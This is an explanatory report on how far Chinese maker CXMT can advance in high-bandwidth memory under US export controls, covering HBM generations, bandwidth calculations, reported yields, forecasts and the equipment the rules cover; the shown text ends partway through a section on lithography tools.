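# How far Chinese high-bandwidth memory can advance under export controls on chipmaking equipment

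## What is high-bandwidth memory, and what would count as a ceiling?

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of thin memory chips placed right beside a processor, which can draw data from it much faster than from ordinary memory. Most leading AI chips use it. Three companies, SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States, control 97% of production, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), an article on export policy. *High Bandwidth Memory* (Freed, Pilz and colleagues, 2026), a primer from the research institute RAND, identifies no other firm that makes HBM at a globally competitive scale.

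Since December 2024, the United States has barred the export of HBM to China. It also restricts many of the machines that a Chinese firm would need to make its own. China's largest memory maker, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), is trying to make HBM anyway. How far it can get depends on those machines and on whether "reaching" a generation of HBM means making a single working sample or a million saleable stacks, which can happen years apart.

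### Why AI processors wait on memory

The chips in an HBM stack are DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the ordinary working memory of computers and phones. Each DRAM cell stores one bit as a charge in a tiny capacitor, with a single transistor as the switch that lets the charge in or out. The memory is called "dynamic" because the charge leaks and the chip has to rewrite every cell many times a second. The cell is small and simple, which makes DRAM cheap per bit. Processors also contain their own memory, called SRAM, which is extremely fast but holds little data for its area, as the chip research firm SemiAnalysis notes. A large AI model does not fit in SRAM, so the processor has to fetch most of the model from DRAM.

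Fetching data from memory is often the slow part of computing. In 1994 the computer scientists William Wulf and Sally McKee coined the term "memory wall" to describe how processors were getting faster much more quickly than memory was. The problem is severe for language models. Each time a model produces a token (a word or a piece of one), the processor has to read through the model's weights, the billions of numbers that store what it learned in training. According to SemiAnalysis' *High-bandwidth memory*, a short technical explainer, this step often involves far more reading than computing, so bandwidth, the amount of data that memory can deliver per second, becomes a main limit on speed. A faster processor with the same memory would then mostly spend more time idle. AI Frontiers put HBM at half the production cost of an AI chip, which gives some idea of what chip designers will pay to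 avoid that.

### How a stack is built

An ordinary memory module has 64 data lines, which run across a circuit board to the processor. An HBM stack has 1,024 or 2,048. A circuit board has no room for that many, so the stack and the processor usually sit on a shared slab of silicon, called an interposer, which has much finer wiring.

Most of the stack consists of DRAM dies, each a single piece of silicon cut from a finished wafer. A "12-high" stack holds twelve DRAM dies. The maker etches narrow holes through each die and fills them with metal to form vertical connections called through-silicon vias, or TSVs. Data travels up and down the stack through these vias, whereas in conventional packages, as Micron explains, it travels around the edges of the chips. The vias are 3 to 5 micrometres wide and less than 100 micrometres deep, according to Zakaria (2025) in *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?*.

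The base die sits under the DRAM and routes signals between the memory dies and the processor. All of the stack's traffic passes through it, so it caps the bandwidth no matter how good the memory above it is. To build the stack, the maker thins the dies, lines up their connections, bonds them, and fills the gaps between them with material that has to hold the stack together and let heat out.

Each generation of HBM sets requirements for the memory dies, the base die and the stacking, and strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. A slow base die makes the stack slow even if the DRAM is excellent, and twelve good dies do not make a working stack if they warp or overheat. The highest generation a Chinese producer can reach is therefore the last one for which it can meet all three requirements.

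### The generations, and how to work out their bandwidth

SK Hynix, working with the processor company AMD, produced the first HBM chip in December 2013. It went into an AMD graphics card for video games in 2015, and a year later Nvidia announced a data-centre processor with HBM. Since then the industry has moved up a ladder of generations. JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, defines the main steps, and an "E" (for "extended") marks a faster version of the step before. The bandwidth of any of them follows from two numbers:

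bandwidth per stack (GB/s) = number of data pins × speed per pin (Gb/s) ÷ 8

Memory bandwidth in bytes is the number of data pins times the speed of each pin in bits, divided by 8. HBM3E has 1,024 data pins running at 9.6 gigabits a second, which gives about 1,229 gigabytes a second. HBM4's pins are slower, at the standard's 8 gigabits a second, but it has 2,048 of them and so carries 2,048 gigabytes a second. HBM's high bandwidth comes mainly from its number of pins. A fast module of DDR5, the usual memory of servers and PCs, also runs at 8 gigabits a second per pin, but it has only 64 data lines and delivers 64 gigabytes a second.

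The difference in bandwidth affects how fast an AI chip can generate text. To produce each token for a single user, a chip running a model with 70 billion one-byte weights must read all of them from memory. Eight HBM3E stacks deliver about 9,830 gigabytes a second, so each pass through the weights takes about 7 milliseconds and the chip can generate at most 140 tokens a second. With eight HBM4 stacks, the pass takes 4.3 milliseconds and the limit rises to about 234 tokens a second. Operators serve many users from each pass, which raises total output but doesn't shorten the pass.

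| Generation | Interface width (bits) | Speed per pin (Gb/s) | Bandwidth per stack (GB/s) | Usual stack height | First volume production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 1,024 | 2.0 | 256 | 4- or 8-high | 2016 |
| HBM2E | 1,024 | 3.2–3.6 | 410–461 | 8-high | 2020 |
| HBM3 | 1,024 | 6.4 | 819 | 8-high, some 12-high | 2022 |
| HBM3E | 1,024 | 9.6 | 1,229 | 8- or 12-high | 2024 |
| HBM4 | 2,048 | 8 in the standard, 10–11 in leading products | 2,048 in the standard, up to about 2,800 in products | 12-high | 2026 |
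| HBM4E | 2,048 | 14–16 in samples | 3,584–4,096 | 12-high in samples | planned for 2027 |

The HBM4 row comes from JEDEC's April 2025 release announcing the standard. The standard allows stacks of 4, 8, 12 or 16 dies, of 24 or 32 gigabits each, so the largest stack holds 16 × 32 ÷ 8 = 64 gigabytes. The HBM2 figures are also JEDEC's, from a release that TechPowerUp reprinted, and the HBM3 figures match the typical device in Electronic Design's *HBM4 and SPHBM4*. The component distributor Ersa Electronics notes that JEDEC has no standard for HBM4E yet, so the HBM4E row uses the figures Samsung and SK Hynix give for their own samples and plans.

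Bandwidth does not depend on stack height, because extra dies add capacity but leave the number of pins at the bottom unchanged. JEDEC's HBM2 standard already specified full bandwidth for stacks of two, four and eight dies. An 8-high HBM4 stack can thus be as fast as a 12-high one, with two-thirds of the memory. Nvidia has reportedly asked its suppliers for a larger share of 8-high HBM4 because of heat, packaging yields and scarce supply (Wang, *Nvidia shifts HBM4 mix toward 8-high as memory supply stays tight*, 2026). Being unable to stack twelve dies would not by itself shut a Chinese maker out of a generation of HBM.

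Generation counts can also mislead, because sources number them differently. Micron calls HBM4 the fourth generation, following the number in its name. Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix has won two-thirds of Nvidia's next-gen high-bandwidth memory orders* (2026) calls it the sixth, because Korean usage counts the E versions separately. A claim that China is "two generations behind" is therefore unclear unless the reader knows which count it uses.

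### Where the foreign makers stand in late 2026

HBM4 is the leading edge, but most of the HBM in service is older. Nvidia's Blackwell processors use HBM3E. Its newer Rubin processors each use up to 288 gigabytes of HBM4, and AMD's MI455 uses up to 432 gigabytes, according to Blocks and Files' *High-bandwidth memory v4 supply takes shape* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in June that the Vera Rubin platform was in full production with memory from all three makers, according to The Korea Herald's *Huang confirms Vera Rubin in full production with Korean memory*. In the second quarter of 2026, most HBM revenue still came from HBM3E.

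The three makers are at different stages of the move from HBM3E to HBM4. SK Hynix, which took half of all HBM revenue in that quarter, told investors in October that it expected HBM4 to overtake HBM3E in both volume and revenue in the last three months of the year (SK Hynix, 2026). According to company statements collected in *HBM3E vs HBM4* (Sean, 2026), Samsung put HBM4 at about 60% of its HBM sales, while Micron said that HBM3E still made up most of its shipments in the 2026 fiscal year.

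SK Hynix (2026) announced in June that it had sent customers 12-high HBM4E samples with 48 gigabytes of capacity and speeds of up to 16 gigabits a second per pin. Samsung has also sent out samples and plans to begin mass production in the first half of 2027, according to DonanımHaber's *Samsung'dan da kötü haber* (2026). Whatever Chinese makers produce in 2027 or 2028 will therefore compete with the HBM4E in the newest foreign systems.

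### CXMT and the names of DRAM nodes

CXMT is the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker. It had 9.5% of global DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to market researcher TrendForce, cited in Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). It runs two factories in Hefei and one in Beijing, each able to process around 100,000 wafers a month, and it listed in Shanghai in July. It sells ordinary memory for phones, PCs and servers, and no Chinese company yet makes HBM in volume.

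Much of the argument over CXMT's prospects is about which DRAM "node" it can manufacture. A node is a generation of the manufacturing process, and each new one packs smaller cells more tightly. DRAM makers named nodes by size in nanometres until they got below 20, then switched to 1x, 1y and 1z, followed by 1α, 1β and 1γ. The "1" stands for ten-something nanometres. Samsung and SK Hynix write the last three as 1a, 1b and 1c. CXMT has its own numbering, and its G4 and G5 correspond roughly to 1z and 1α.

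The letters are trade names, and one maker's 1z is not identical to another's. The half-pitch, which is half the distance from one line to the next in a repeating pattern, is a more reliable measure. The analysis firm TechInsights measured a half-pitch of 14.8 nanometres for the finest repeating pattern on CXMT's G4, and CXMT itself gives 11.95 nanometres for G5. Smaller cells let a maker fit more bits on a die, and a new node usually makes chips faster and cooler-running too. Zakaria reports that Micron gained 15% in speed and cut power use by 20% between 1β and 1γ. Heat from the lower dies in a stack has to escape through the upper ones, so the power saving may matter as much as the speed.

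No standard ties an HBM generation to a particular DRAM node, and manufacturers have chosen different nodes for the same generation. An older node makes later generations harder to build, because the dies run hotter, store less data or fall short of the speed customers want.

### Four meanings of "reaching" a generation

The lowest bar is a working sample. A maker can build a large batch of stacks, discard most of them and send the best to a customer. Slow workarounds for missing tools hardly matter at this stage, because samples don't have to be made quickly or cheaply.

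The next stage is risk production, an early run on the real production line before the maker has fully qualified the product and its process. The maker bears the risk that much of the output will be scrap. Specifications can still change at this stage. Tom's Hardware cautions in *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* that CXMT's eventual products may differ from the stacks it is making now.

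Volume production at a tolerable yield is a much harder test. Yield is the share of output that works, and the tolerable level depends on whether buyers will pay enough for the good stacks to cover the cost of the bad ones. Chinese buyers are unusually willing to pay. Foreign HBM bought through unofficial channels can cost them several times the normal price, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. A Chinese line could therefore keep running at a yield that would be disastrous for SK Hynix, especially with state backing. But every failed stack uses up wafers and factory time, so a low yield limits output even when high prices or state money cover the losses.

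The highest bar is a product that matches the speed, heat, capacity and reliability of the stacks that SK Hynix or Samsung sells under the same name.

Whether China has HBM3E depends on which of these standards one applies. CXMT has sent samples to customers and begun risk production, but only 20% to 30% of its output works, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3.

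Even a company with every tool it wants takes time to get from one bar to the next. SK Hynix, the market leader, shipped its first 12-layer HBM4 samples in March 2025 (James, 2025) and had a mass-production system in place that September. Its volume shipments to Nvidia began only at the end of June 2026, fifteen months after the first samples, according to *SK Hynix reportedly starts Nvidia HBM4 shipments ahead of September ramp* (Wang, 2026).

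Export controls further widen the gap between making samples and producing in volume. A maker that lacks a tool can usually still build the chip, but it has to use several steps on older machines in place of one step on the right machine, and each added step takes time and spoils some dies. Those delays and losses are tolerable for samples but may make volume production impractical. The ceiling for samples should therefore be higher than the ceiling for volume production, probably by a generation or more. The ceiling for matching foreign performance is lower still, and it moves because foreign makers keep raising the speed of their products.

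Memory makers raise bandwidth within a generation without changing its name. A processor designer can tell from the name how the memory will connect, which for HBM4 is through 2,048 data pins in 32 independent channels, but can tell much less about how fast those pins run. JEDEC's release gives HBM4 speeds of "up to 8 Gb/s" per pin, Zakaria treats the same 8 as a minimum, and a design guide from Siemens (2026) lists speeds from 6.4 to 12.8. Across 2,048 pins, the guide's range gives 1,638 to 3,277 gigabytes a second, a factor of two. The guide also mentions advanced HBM3E at 12.4 gigabits a second per pin, or 1,587 gigabytes a second, about 3% below the slowest HBM4.

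Customers buy high-bandwidth memory for its speed, which can vary widely within one generation. Nvidia first announced Rubin with 13 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth and later raised the target to 22. Spread over eight stacks of 36 gigabytes, that is a rise from about 6.3 to about 10.7 gigabits a second per pin, all within HBM4. In late 2025 Micron's HBM4 reached about 9 gigabits a second, by Zakaria's account, while its Korean rivals were at 10 or more. Early in 2026 SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of Micron's share of Rubin's memory to zero because Micron's HBM4 samples fell short of the 11 gigabits a second that Nvidia wanted, according to NOWnews' *三星領先業界量產全球首款HBM4並率先出貨 問鼎記憶體市場*. By June Micron had won a share, though a smaller one than its two rivals.

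A Chinese maker could end up in the same position with less chance of catching up. HBM4 from CXMT running at 6.4 gigabits a second per pin would carry a third more data than ordinary HBM3E, which would be a real gain for a Chinese AI chip. Each stack would still carry about 40% less than Rubin draws from each of its stacks.

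## What has China made so far, and what ceilings have been predicted?

Reports credit CXMT with HBM2 in 2024, HBM3 in 2025 and HBM3E in 2026, though it sells none of them in volume. CXMT says very little in public, so nearly everything outsiders know about these products comes from unnamed people, market analysts and the Asian trade press. In *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, a study for SemiAnalysis, Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) found no mention of HBM in the prospectus for the company's July listing.

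### From HBM2 to HBM3E

In August 2024 the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES reported that CXMT had begun mass production of HBM2. That was about two years earlier than expected, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule*, and the yield was unknown. Before the US rules of December 2024, CXMT had ordered equipment from American and Japanese suppliers, and the American toolmakers Applied Materials and Lam Research had received export licences to supply it.

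CXMT's HBM output at the end of 2025 was probably too small to call mass production. Wang and colleagues estimate that the company was using only about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM, out of a total capacity of 265,000. Ordinary memory brought in roughly 99% of its revenue that year.

CXMT then skipped HBM2E. In *Mapping China's HBM Advances*, an analysis from spring 2025, Ray Wang suggested that it did so because most Chinese AI chips already used HBM2E from foreign suppliers, and few designers would still want it by the time CXMT had a version to sell.

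By October 2025 CXMT had reportedly delivered HBM3 samples to Huawei and its partners, with large-scale manufacturing to follow in 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap*. CXMT made the memory dies on its 16-nanometre process, G4. The samples may have been slow. The market research firm Counterpoint Research put CXMT's HBM samples at 4.4 gigabits a second per pin, according to an article that a user reposted in the forum thread *Chinese semiconductor thread II*. This evidence is thin, but if the figure is right, a stack with 1,024 pins would deliver about 563 gigabytes a second, nearly a third less than standard HBM3.

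Mass production did not start on time. In April 2026 Tsai, in *CXMT HBM3 timeline slips, mass production unlikely in 2026*, relayed Korean reports of new uncertainty about the schedule. Mujtaba, in *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*, wrote that CXMT had delayed the project to the second half of the year. The company remained ambitious, as DIGITIMES reported in April in *CXMT targets 12-layer HBM production by 2027, closing gap with Korea*. In June Wang and colleagues judged that CXMT was still struggling to stabilise its supply of 8-high HBM3 and was having more trouble with 12-high. As late as July, Financial News (2026) still described CXMT's HBM3 as samples for Huawei.

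At the end of August, the American news site The Information reported that CXMT had begun risk production of the next generation, HBM3E (Solca, 31 August 2026, *China's CXMT makes important brakthrough to produce HBM3E memory chips*). CXMT had sent small quantities for testing to T-Head, Alibaba's chip division, and to Cambricon, an AI chip designer in Beijing. Both planned to use the memory in commercial products in 2027 if the tests went well, and CXMT planned to expand capacity that year, according to Asianet Newsable's *China's CXMT starts HBM3E production amid US semiconductor curbs*. None of the three companies confirmed the report. Neil Shah of Counterpoint called CXMT's HBM capability "unproven at scale."

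On 28 October, Reuters reported that CXMT planned to start limited production of HBM3E within two months, by the end of December (Popa, 2026, *CXMT to start AI memory production*, carried by The Standard). Customers had received two versions of the memory, a standard design and an updated one with changes meant to raise the yield. CXMT had started developing HBM3E as early as 2024, well before its HBM3 samples reached Huawei, so it seems to have worked on the two generations at the same time. On 3 November, *中CXMT D램 기술 진전···HBM은 삼성·SK와 격차* (고, 2026) described the same situation, with low yields, high costs, and limited production for Chinese AI chip firms.

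Technical trouble may explain only part of the delay. Ordinary DRAM was so scarce in early 2026 that CXMT's operating margin reached about 70%. A wafer of ordinary DRAM also holds more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM. Wang and colleagues conclude that CXMT has good commercial reasons to put ordinary DRAM first, although they expect government pressure to push it towards HBM. These commercial reasons make a missed HBM date weaker evidence of a technical limit.

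### What the yield figures measure

All the published figures suggest that most of CXMT's HBM fails, but they are hard to compare because they cover different products and stages of manufacture.

An HBM maker loses output mainly when making the dies and when assembling them into stacks. Front-end yield is the share of dies on a finished wafer that work, and back-end yield is the share of assembled stacks that pass testing. Multiplying the two gives the share of all dies that end up in a working stack.

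| Source | Product | Reported yield | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article reposted in *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, about late 2025 | HBM, probably HBM3 | 10–20% | Not stated |
| Wang and colleagues, June 2026 | 8-high HBM3 | 35% × 70%, about 25% | A model of front-end and back-end yield |
| Korean press report, September 2026 | 8-high HBM3 | 25–30%, of which about 70% pass the final test, leaving 18–21% | Initial yield, then final test |
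| Reuters, October 2026 | HBM3E | 20–30% | Share of chips that meet specifications, stage not stated |

The SemiAnalysis figure is an estimate, not a production measurement, and it assumes that CXMT tests its dies and stacks only the good ones. If CXMT stacked untested dies at a front-end yield of 35%, all eight dies would be good in only about one stack in 4,400.

The September figures come from the Korean outlet Chosun. *80% брака. Китайцы сами освоили выпуск передовой памяти HBM3*, a Russian summary of its report, gives the initial yield and the pass rate in the final test. DonanımHaber's *Çin'in HBM rakibi çuvalladı*, a Turkish summary, puts the result at about 80 failures in every 100 chips. SemiAnalysis's 25% already allows for losses in final testing, so it is more comparable to Chosun's somewhat lower final yield of 18% to 21% than to Chosun's initial yield of 25% to 30%.

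It is also unclear whether Chosun's initial yield counts the dies that failed on the wafer. If it counts only assembled stacks, and SemiAnalysis's front-end yield of 35% is right, only 6% or 7% of the dies CXMT makes for HBM end up in a stack it can sell.

These sources may not be independent. The same 70% appears in SemiAnalysis's June model and in Chosun's September report, so one may have drawn on the other, or both on the same people. Reuters got its figure, which is for a newer product, from two people familiar with the matter. The similar figures give some reassurance that roughly a quarter of the output works, but they are weak evidence about the trend. A yield of about 25% on HBM3 in June and on HBM3E in October could mean that CXMT has stopped improving, or that it has improved enough to get the same yield from a harder product.

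The accounts also differ on where the losses occur. In SemiAnalysis's model, 65% of dies fail on the wafer and only 30% of stacks fail afterwards. Chosun's sources say the main difficulty is in joining the dies, and above all in the through-silicon vias, of which each chip may have about 3,000. Part of the disagreement could come from how faults are classified. Zakaria treats making vias as a front-end step, so one account could count a die with a faulty via as a bad die while the other counts it as a stacking problem.

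For comparison, Samsung's yield on HBM4, a newer and harder product than HBM3E, was below 60% when mass production began in February 2026 and had reached 80% by August, according to TrendForce's *Samsung's HBM4 Yield Reportedly Hits 80% as HBM Race Heats Up* (2026). Yields can evidently rise quickly once production starts, but Samsung had years of experience with earlier generations of HBM, while CXMT is still learning on its first HBM products. In late 2025 some experts told Zakaria that CXMT's HBM3 yield would probably not pass 40% until the second half of 2026. With that half-year almost over, the latest reports still put the yield at 30% or less.

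### Other Chinese projects

No other Chinese company appears close to CXMT. XMC, a contract chipmaker in Wuhan, has been building an HBM line since February 2024. The line is small, at 3,000 wafers a month, and no one has confirmed any output from it, according to Tom's Hardware.

Until July 2026, XMC belonged to YMTC, China's leading maker of flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off. YMTC has long experience with hybrid bonding, a way of joining wafers directly that the HBM industry is expected to need for taller stacks. In September 2025, YMTC was exploring a partnership with CXMT on HBM, according to Tom's Hardware's *YMTC and CXMT team up to accelerate Chinese domestic HBM production*. It was also developing its own process for etching vias, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Firms Attempt to Enter HBM Market*. But making HBM requires good DRAM to stack, and YMTC's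 current DRAM line is a trial of about 5,000 wafers a month.

Two smaller firms are further behind. Fujian Jinhua (JHICC) makes an older type of memory, DDR4, on a 25-nanometre process and sells about 90% of it to Huawei. SwaySure, a state-funded company in Shenzhen, has not finished its 28-nanometre line, and the memory analyst Jim Handy told Tom's Hardware he doubts the line could make HBM.

Huawei has no memory factory, but it says it has designed two types of HBM. In March 2026 it launched an AI card with 112 gigabytes of HBM, and it has not said who makes the memory. The card is poor evidence of Chinese production because, according to Wang and colleagues, Chinese firms still obtain foreign HBM3 through third countries.

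The same study predicts that Huawei and CXMT will develop custom HBM, which would not belong to any JEDEC standard generation but could make up for some of CXMT's disadvantage in bandwidth.

### How past forecasts have fared

Forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated CXMT. They expected HBM2 in 2026, but it arrived in some quantity in 2024. SemiAnalysis, as quoted by Ray Wang, wrote in January 2024 that CXMT's HBM3E could begin shipping by mid-2025. As far as anyone has reported, CXMT had not delivered even HBM3 samples by then, and the first reports of HBM3E in small quantities came more than a year later.

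In December 2024, Ray Wang estimated that CXMT was six to eight years behind the leaders overall. About four months later, he cut his estimate to roughly four years, after reports that CXMT was working on HBM3 and planned to mass-produce it in 2026.

Ray Wang's own central forecast from that spring was that mass production of HBM3 would begin in the first half of 2026, but it did not. He also thought CXMT was unlikely to bring HBM3E to market by the end of 2026, which remains uncertain. If CXMT keeps to the schedule that Reuters reported, limited production will begin just before the end of the year, though the first commercial products to use the memory are not due until 2027. His article also gave a 2027 date for mass production of HBM3E, but that came from Hyundai Motor Securities, a brokerage in Seoul. Wang considered it too early to make his own forecast for HBM3E. The brokerage's date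 could still prove right, and CXMT's reported plan to expand capacity in 2027 is consistent with it.

The Tom's Hardware article *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production*, citing Chosun Biz, predicted that China would produce its own HBM3 by the end of 2026, which is now only weeks away. With yields around 20%, CXMT could at best produce token quantities by then.

The best recent prediction came from Wang and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, who in June 2026 saw a growing chance that CXMT would skip HBM3 and concentrate on 8-high and 12-high HBM3E. They reasoned that customers would want something more competitive by 2027, when most new AI chips would use HBM3E or later. News of HBM3E risk production came ten weeks later. CXMT may not have dropped HBM3, however, since Chosun was still reporting on its HBM3 yields in September. *HBM 기술 개발 현황과 기업 History* (2026), a Korean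 investment note from early July, makes the same prediction, but it follows SemiAnalysis's argument so closely that it adds little independent support.

Judged by product name, HBM3 is late and HBM3E is roughly on time, but the real difference is probably smaller. The test results were similar to HBM3's, so the memory CXMT plans to make this winter may be close to the product Ray Wang expected in the first half of 2026, under a newer name. If so, his forecast was about six months too early for a limited run and more than six months too early for volume production.

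The same problem affects estimates of how far behind CXMT is. *Is CXMT real threat to memory dominance of Samsung, SK hynix?* (Korea Times, 2026) cites industry officials who put the gap at three to four years. People familiar with CXMT put it at three to five, according to Asianet Newsable. SK Hynix began mass-producing HBM3 in June 2022, so CXMT is already about four and a half years behind on that generation. SK Hynix reached HBM3E in 2024, so the gap will be about three years if CXMT starts volume production of HBM3E in 2027. Some of that apparent narrowing would come from skipping a generation.

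### Zakaria's estimate, and the problem of stacking

In late 2025, Zakaria predicted that if export controls stayed as they were, CXMT could probably reach HBM4, though with a weaker version than its rivals sell. He expected HBM4E and later generations to be very difficult.

He reached this by looking for the first serious obstacle in each part of the stack. For the memory dies, he judged that CXMT's process at the time, roughly 1z, was good enough for generations up to HBM3. Existing lithography could probably take CXMT two nodes further, to 1β, which Micron had reached with the same kind of equipment. After that, the lack of EUV machines would make progress extremely difficult, so the DRAM alone puts HBM4E in doubt.

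The base die becomes a problem one generation earlier, at HBM4, because SK Hynix and Samsung moved to advanced logic processes that Chinese factories cannot match at a reasonable yield. CXMT could make the base die on a memory process, which Zakaria estimated would reduce bandwidth by about 10%, or on a less advanced 12-nanometre logic process. To make a competitive HBM4E, it would need either a breakthrough at SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, or help from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, which might refuse the order for political reasons.

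He expected stacking to slow CXMT without stopping it, because the controls did not cover the machines that bond the dies.

Zakaria gave no date for HBM4 beyond suggesting that it might take several years. He also set no minimum yield, so a few thousand expensive stacks could arguably satisfy his estimate. CXMT's progress since then does not show whether he was right, because no one has reported which process CXMT uses for its HBM3E dies. If it is still G4, CXMT has gone one generation further than Zakaria thought that process could go, although the HBM3-like performance suggests that he was right in substance. If it is the newer G5, CXMT has taken the first of the two steps he expected.

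Wang and colleagues instead see stacking as the major obstacle for CXMT's HBM. They say dies crack, warp, overheat or bond badly, and that these problems grow as CXMT moves from 8-high to 12-high stacks and on to HBM3E. Their study is not entirely consistent on this point. They also call packaging relatively manageable, since CXMT and its partners face fewer export controls there, and in their own yield model more dies fail on the wafer than in the stack.

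The two views are compatible if stacking determines how soon and in what volume CXMT can produce each generation, while lithography and the base die determine the last generation it can reach. CXMT can get better at stacking dies through practice, but practice won't get it an EUV machine. That reasoning favours Zakaria's higher ceiling, as long as CXMT learns fast enough for it to be useful. Even SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, which have far more experience, still lose 12-high HBM4 stacks to cracking and heat. CXMT's target of mass-producing 12-layer HBM by 2027 will be an early test of how quickly it can learn.

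## Which equipment do the export controls bar, and which do they leave open?

CXMT can no longer rely on American companies to supply advanced chipmaking equipment or service the machines it already has. It can still buy some of the same kinds of equipment from Japan and the Netherlands, including older immersion lithography machines. US rules barely restrict the bonding machines that join HBM dies.

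### How the rules have grown

The US controls on Chinese chipmaking began on 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes the Commerce Department's export rules, started requiring licences for tools it judged essential to advanced chips. It also limited the help Americans could give Chinese plants making those chips. In October 2023 it extended the licence requirement to more tools.

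The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*, released in December 2024, first restricted exports of HBM itself. Exporters now need a licence to send China any HBM that delivers more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre of its footprint, and the bureau refuses applications for Chinese buyers by default. Every HBM stack then in production exceeded that limit. A stack covers roughly 100 square millimetres, so HBM2 delivers about 2.6 gigabytes a second per square millimetre and HBM3 about 8. The limit applies whether or not the memory follows a JEDEC standard. HBM already packaged with a processor falls under the separate rules for AI chips.

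The December package also added new categories of tools, including etchers for through-silicon vias, and two foreign direct product rules, which extend US law to goods that foreign companies make with American technology. One rule covers the most sensitive tools going to any buyer in China. The other covers a much wider range of equipment, but at first applied only to certain companies on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. Both can cover a foreign machine merely because it contains a chip, and the bureau's guidance is to presume that any chip came from a factory with at least one American tool.

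Six weeks later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) made two changes that matter more to CXMT. The bureau extended the wider of the two rules to every Chinese plant that makes advanced logic chips or advanced DRAM, whether or not the plant's owner is on the Entity List. It also broadened the definition of advanced DRAM to include CXMT's main products. Companies had to comply by 31 January 2025.

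These rules still govern chipmaking tools in December 2026. The bureau's newest rule, which took effect on 19 November, deals mainly with AI chips and remote access to data centres, though it also tightens a rule for contract chipmakers. A summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), lists no changes to the controls on chipmaking equipment.

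### When DRAM counts as advanced

American suppliers need a licence to send almost anything, even ordinary items, for use in production at a plant that makes advanced DRAM. From 2022, DRAM counted as advanced if its half-pitch was 18 nanometres or less. The bureau dropped that measure in December 2024 because chipmakers could get round it by using a more compact cell or stacking dies, which fit in more memory without reducing the half-pitch.

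| Measure | October 2022 | December 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-pitch | 18 nm or less | dropped | dropped |
| Area of one memory cell | none | below 0.0019 µm² | below 0.0026 µm² |
| Memory density | none | above 0.288 Gb/mm² | above 0.20 Gb/mm² |
| Through-silicon vias per die | none | none | more than 3,000 |

DRAM counts as advanced if it meets any one of these conditions. The December figures restated the old 18-nanometre limit. In the usual DRAM layout, a cell has the area of six squares, each one half-pitch wide, so a half-pitch of 18 nanometres gives 6 × 18² = 1,944 square nanometres, or about 0.0019 square micrometres.

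CXMT's G4 process fell just outside that limit. TechInsights took apart a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip made on G4 and found a cell area of about 0.0020 square micrometres and a density of about 0.24 gigabits per square millimetre. A cell of that size corresponds to a half-pitch of √(2,000 ÷ 6), or about 18.3 nanometres. TechInsights gives G4's half-pitch as 14.8 nanometres, but that figure describes only the finest pattern on the chip, and the other lines that set the size of a cell are further apart.

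In January the Bureau of Industry and Security said that its earlier figures came from a theoretical industry roadmap and did not match the DRAM that factories make. By the same formula, the new limit on cell area corresponds to a half-pitch of 20.8 nanometres, and G4 is well below that.

G5 meets even the December test. If its cells shrank in proportion to the half-pitch, which fell from 14.8 to 11.95 nanometres, they measure about 0.0013 square micrometres. Tom's Hardware reports that CXMT says G5 yields at least 50% more dies per wafer than G4. That would put G5's density at 0.36 gigabits per square millimetre or more.

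| CXMT product | Cell area (µm²) | Density (Gb/mm²) | Advanced in December 2024? | Advanced since January 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDR5 on G4 | 0.0020 | 0.24 | No | Yes |
| Single HBM3 die on G4 | 0.0020 | about 0.16 | No | Yes |
| 8-high HBM3 stack on G4 | 0.0020 | about 1.3 | Yes | Yes |
| LPDDR5X (phone memory) on G5 | about 0.0013 | 0.36 or more | Yes | Yes |

The HBM figures assume 16-gigabit dies of about 100 square millimetres. For a stack, the bureau divides total capacity by footprint, so stacking eight dies multiplies the density by eight. The vias and wide interface take up room, so a single HBM die is less dense than ordinary DRAM and would pass the density test even now.

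The via count covers HBM dies that the cell-area and density criteria would miss, such as those a company makes on an old process with large cells and sends elsewhere unstacked. Chosun's figure of about 3,000 vias for CXMT's HBM is right at the limit, but G4 and G5 dies meet the cell-area criterion anyway.

The definition applies to plants, and the bureau treats each building as a separate plant unless production can run across connected buildings. An older line in its own building could in principle fall outside the definition. The wording is less clear about a new factory that has not started production. The December guidance partly covers this case by treating an order for advanced equipment from a plant that supposedly makes older chips as a warning sign, which the supplier must resolve before shipping.

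### Which tools are on the lists

The US Bureau of Industry and Security divides advanced tools between a strict list and a conditional one. Tools on the strict list need a licence for any buyer in China. Those on the conditional list can also be used to make older chips, so exporters generally need a licence only if the buyer is making advanced chips or is on the Entity List.

Immersion lithography machines appear on both lists. The rules first identify them by the finest feature they can print, using this formula:

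resolution = 0.25 × wavelength of the light ÷ numerical aperture of the lens

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. An immersion machine uses 193-nanometre light and has an aperture of 1.35, so the smallest feature it can print is about 36 nanometres, which is within the controlled range of 45 or less. A lens working in air cannot have an aperture above 1, so a dry machine using the same light cannot print features smaller than about 48 nanometres and is on neither list.

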